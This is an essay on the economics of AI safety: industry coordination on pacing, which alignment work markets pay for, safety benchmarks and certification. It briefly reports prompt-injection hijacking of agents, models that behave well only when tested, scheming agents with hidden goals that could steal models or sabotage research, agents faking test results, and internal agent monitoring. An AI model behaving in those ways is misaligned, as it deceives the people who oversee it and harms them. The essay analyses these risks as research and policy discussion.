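| Only A delays | −$1 billion | $2 billion |
| Both delay | $1 billion | $1 billion |

Companies A and B are both better off if both delay than if neither does. But each earns $1 billion more by not delaying, whatever the other does. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe this problem and argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, lose little if others cheat, gain little by cheating, and share the benefits of success and the harm from failure.

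The first step in Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can verify what a company does. This is meant to make trust easier between rivals, who can't see each other's training schedules. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, though Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to delay releases can look like a cartel. The third step is for governments to seek agreement with China.

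More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. By November, Amodei was calling for legislation, arguing that one company that ignored safety standards could put the public at risk even if most followed them. A law would also change the payoffs in the example. If B had to pay a $2 billion penalty for refusing to delay, it would do better to delay, and A could afford to delay too.

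Anthropic has not always waited for the rest of the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing, but says it doesn't always. He had concluded from the S-1 that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would not pace itself unless the rest of the industry did too.

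A developer with a modest lead could delay by six weeks and still be ahead. Amodei says that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead. If American developers alone coordinated on the same delay, they would not lose ground to each other, but they would lose between an eighth and a quarter of their lead over China.

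The law Amodei proposes might cost developers less in current sales than a ban on releases would. For 60 to 90 days, they could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, but this restriction would not stop them from selling it. They would lose revenue later, because the next model would take longer to build. Under other parts of the proposal, regulators could block the release of any model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

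Such rules may be easier on companies that are already ahead. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share sale, can afford government testing, resident evaluators and a long wait, while a company trying to catch up would have to meet the same requirements with far less money. The proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they became serious competitors. Once they did, the law would protect the leaders' market share as well as the public.

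## Which alignment work does the market pay for, and who gets the return?

The law Amodei wants would require leading developers to do some safety work whether or not it pays. Some people think much of this work already pays, because a company can't keep selling a badly behaved model.

### The case that safety sells

In *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), Haydn Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that a model has to be safe to succeed commercially. OpenAI had reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Belfield contrasted this with two products that could earn nothing once their companies had taken them down. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot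 Tay 16 hours after release in 2016 because it made racist statements, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days in 2022 because it invented academic papers.

These products differed in many ways besides safety, and Belfield also credits ChatGPT's interface and word of mouth. Anyone could also see their faults within hours. Even an obvious fault doesn't always ruin a developer. SpaceXAI, for example, grew after Grok praised Hitler.

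In online debates among AI safety researchers in 2023, some writers argued that alignment could decide who wins the race to build human-level AI, because governments and the public would not let a company deploy a system with, for example, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Even if they blocked such systems in only half of possible futures, a convincing solution would be worth a huge amount to the company that had it. The writers also argued that people supervise models by judging their output, which stops working when a model writes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow. Businesses would hesitate to use such a model widely without some other assurance that it would obey the law.

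OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument, since an alignment failure kept a finished model off the market. But OpenAI shelved it voluntarily, and a less cautious developer might have released it. The argument depends on governments and the public stopping such a developer, so it is a prediction about politics as much as about customers. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules in September 2026.

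A more modest argument is that some kinds of work are both profitable and useful for safety. An "alignment windfall" is an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise its profits within a year. InstructGPT's training may be an example. Another may be Elicit, a research assistant that splits each task into small steps modelled on a systematic review, a strict method for finding and weighing all the studies on a question. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the results, so they value being able to check each step. If developers built very powerful systems this way, people could supervise them more easily. But many customers want the opposite, such as an agent that works alone for half an hour and then shows them what it has made.

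Safety work can also pay by attracting staff, even if it doesn't impress customers. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and many would rather work for a company they think is responsible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. But a company can lose this advantage. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

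### Who sees the benefit?

The usual reply to the optimists is that customers pay a company to fix the faults they notice. In *ceselder's shortform*, ceselder partly agrees that alignment is now the biggest obstacle to selling agents, since no company wants its product to leak personal details or fake test results, but doubts that this applies to all essential safety research. For example, preventing a model from scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) may do little for profits, and the same money could go into making the model more engaging. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* similarly questioned whether the methods companies develop for products are suited to preventing catastrophes.

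Critics also worry that a company may train its model until customers stop complaining and then conclude that the model is safe, when it has only learned to seem safe. If the market already pays for visible improvements, donors who want to prevent catastrophes would probably achieve more by funding work the market doesn't pay for.

How far this reply holds depends on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who can see the benefit | Does a customer have a reason to pay? |
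|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | The user, almost at once | Yes |
| Reporting honestly what the agent did | The user, if she checks or the fault comes to light | Yes, but she may reward a convincing lie instead |
| Resisting hijacking | A company's security staff, by testing | Yes |
| Interpretability | Mostly the developer's own researchers | Only for products that come out of it |
| Detecting models that behave well only when tested | Hardly anyone, until something goes wrong | Rarely |

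An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. A bank can test for this before it buys. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. Counting only valid answers, the models resisted between 31% and 94% of attacks. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, did best, so a buyer wouldn't necessarily get this protection by paying for the most capable model.

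Interpretability is the study of a model's internal activity to work out what the model is doing and why. Customers seldom buy it directly, but it can improve products in ways they notice. For example, Anthropic's newer weapons filter costs less to run partly because it checks the model's internal activity. ceselder also doubts that interpretability raises profits, but this may be too pessimistic about the work that makes safeguards cheaper.

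Alignment work on models that behave well only when tested is the hardest to sell. In the draft prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic told investors that models' possible awareness of its tests was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Customers have far less access to the models, so they are unlikely to assess their safety any better.

But developers use their own agents too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitoring program blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or over 21,000. About 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. Most were presumably not signs of hidden goals, but an agent with hidden goals could steal a developer's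 models or sabotage its research. The developer therefore has a reason to look for such goals even if no customer would pay it to. It has less reason to look for behaviour that would harm only strangers.

### Do safety scores rise with capability anyway?

If models become safer simply by becoming more capable, developers will make them safer while building better products, and nobody needs to pay for safety separately.

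Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined this by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of results that differs most between models, and this score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

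| What a high score on the test means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethical norms | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Resisting attempts to talk the model into harmful answers | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back to her | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

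The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Around half of the safety tests also largely measured capability. Ren and colleagues warn that a company can therefore present a larger model as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

The scores that rise with capability mostly measure what customers want, such as accurate and helpful answers. Sycophancy, which many users like, got worse in more capable models. The risk from dangerous knowledge also rose, almost by definition, because a model that knows more chemistry knows more about chemical weapons.

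Despite these correlations, alignment training may still improve the qualities that rise with capability. All the chat models had further training after learning to continue text, so comparing them can't show what that training contributed. The InstructGPT study compared versions of the same original model, and raters preferred the one with alignment training. Developers with more money can also afford larger models and more alignment work, which would make capability and safety rise together even if neither caused the other.

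Later studies mostly find that safe behavior is only weakly linked to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable agents were generally safer at operating computers, but it excluded tasks that agents failed to complete. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. A developer that wants safer behavior therefore has to pay for at least some of the safety work separately.

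A model can also look safe because it is weak. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked safest on a test that measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it may have been unable to complete the tasks. On another test, in which models judge records of agents' actions, it wrongly classified 96% of the harmless records as unsafe. The main score on that second test is misleading too, since a program that labelled every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

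Wang and colleagues also checked whether safer models did better on a set of retail customer-service tasks. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found no detectable link between any of three safety scores and success. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only a strong link, so safety might still help or hurt moderately.

### Who gains when a method spreads?

Even when alignment work improves a product, the developer that paid for it may not keep the benefit. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an early version of the method behind InstructGPT, and much of the industry now trains models in a similar way. Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest rival.

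Suppose a new training method makes agents more reliable, and adds $25 million a month to the whole industry's profits once every developer uses it. The developer that invents it has 40% of the market, so it gets $10 million of this. While it alone has the method, it earns an extra $30 million a month, because customers switch to it from its rivals. The method costs $150 million to develop, and a better one replaces it after a year. If rivals copy it after *n* months, the inventor's extra profit over the year, before the cost of development, is

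30*n* + 10(12 − *n*) = 120 + 20*n*

million dollars. This covers the $150 million only if the inventor has the method to itself for at least a month and a half. If rivals copy it at once, the inventor loses $30 million on a method that earns the industry $300 million.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* that American companies' research and development was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. The gap could be wider for alignment research, because some of the benefit goes to third parties who buy nothing from any developer.

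A developer that invents an alignment method could keep it secret, but then its rivals' agents would stay less safe. The more commercially valuable alignment becomes, the more reason developers have to hide what they learn, so safety methods may spread more slowly if demand is as strong as optimists expect. But developers have reasons to publish, because researchers like to work where they can publish, outsiders may find mistakes, and an accident at a careless rival can hurt the whole industry. A developer that publishes also keeps some advantages, such as skilled staff and data about how customers use its product.

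An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. If this works, rivals will match Anthropic's safety, and Anthropic will lose some of whatever commercial advantage it gained by being safer. That would achieve the company's stated aim but disappoint any shareholder who expected the advantage to last.

### What developers spend

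Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research. The estimate covers a single week, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Business Today describes it as the share of computing for AI-driven research that goes to safety, while EconoTimes describes it as the share of all computing for AI research that goes to AI-driven research, in which case it isn't about safety.

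The 6% probably understates Anthropic's effort. The company calls it conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. InstructGPT's final training step, for example, used very little computing, but Jan Leike, one of the researchers behind it, put the cost of this kind of training at 5% to 20% of the model's total cost once salaries and paid raters were included. The 6% also leaves out some of the alignment work that customers are most willing to pay for if Anthropic counts instruction following as product development rather than safety.

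OpenAI promised much more in July 2023, when it said it would give a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. The promise covered one team and a fixed stock of computing power, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's weekly figure. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics, which is well above either company's figure.

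Anthropic didn't disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research. It called the work "resource-intensive" and the returns unclear, according to Wang and Soni, but it also wrote that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". These statements are compatible because a company can expect a reward without knowing its size. Anthropic didn't say in that sentence, however, that the reward would go to whichever developer did the work.

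If several developers published such figures every quarter, researchers could see whether safety spending falls when competition gets tougher. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish similar measurements.

### Certification

If buyers can't tell which developers are careful, an organisation they trust could inspect developers for them. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of independent certification in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper. They claim that a firm that pays for safety teams and testing can't charge a premium for them, because customers can't distinguish it from a firm that only advertises its responsibility. Openness may not help the careful firm either, because publishing its system's weaknesses gives useful information to competitors and people who want to sue, a problem that a firm avoids by saying little.

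They support the claim about premiums mainly with Akerlof's argument about used cars, and offer no price data. They also cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise, and 14% (about eight people) rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey suggests that some investors believe safety helps companies financially but can't judge it well, and it doesn't show what customers will pay. Claude Code costs more than Codex, which may be a counterexample to the claim if Anthropic's reputation for safety helped to justify the higher price.

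Papakonstantinou and colleagues also assessed ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act and several voluntary standards. By their scoring, six give buyers no usable signal, and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label gives a strong one. None of the ten schemes requires evidence that a system benefits anyone.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues are encouraged by SOC 2, a standard for auditing how well a company protects its customers' data. No law required it, but large companies began to demand independent security audits from their suppliers, and those who wanted the business had to comply. The same could happen with AI agents. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that many buyers care more about price, convenience and brand, so they want certificates to count in purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance pricing. In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot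 programme for independent organisations to verify whether AI systems meet the state's safety goals.

A lax certificate can be worse than none. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The seal's issuer checked applicants only lightly, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from displaying the seal.

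Much also depends on who pays the inspectors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

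AI agents are harder to audit than factory chimneys. Wang and colleagues showed that one safety score can't represent safety in general, so a certificate would have to state which behaviour the certifier tested. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a certificate for the old model proves little about the new one. Partly for this reason, Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to keep monitoring systems after release.

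### Outside evaluators and firms that sell assurance

Evaluators who work inside a developer can see more than a certifier who visits once a year. Anthropic plans to admit such evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

Outside evaluators sometimes contradict a developer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks of using AI to automate research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, partly because the sample was too small.

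A company choosing a coding agent has little reason to act on this criticism, even if it fully accepts it, because most of the risk falls on others. Independent checks help buyers pay for good behaviour that they want but can't see, but do much less to encourage spending on behaviour that mainly protects other people, unless governments or insurers also act on the results.

Companies can also sell safety work as a product. *AI safety needs startups* argues that this helps research spread, because an executive who doesn't understand a technical risk can still approve a purchase that reduces it. Apart's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* describes business opportunities in monitoring, interpretability and matching models to users' intentions. In 2025, investors including Anthropic put $50 million into Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. This funding shows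 that investors expect a market, but not how much customers will spend.

This arrangement changes who gets the return. An assurance firm that serves many developers can spread the cost of a new method over all of them, while a single developer has to recover it from its own sales before rivals catch up. The firm can also sell to the companies that use agents, so its income needn't depend on pleasing the developers it checks. But it still has to sell what its customers want. Businesses will pay to stop agents from leaking their data or obeying a hijacker. Developers and governments are the most likely buyers of a test for hidden goals.
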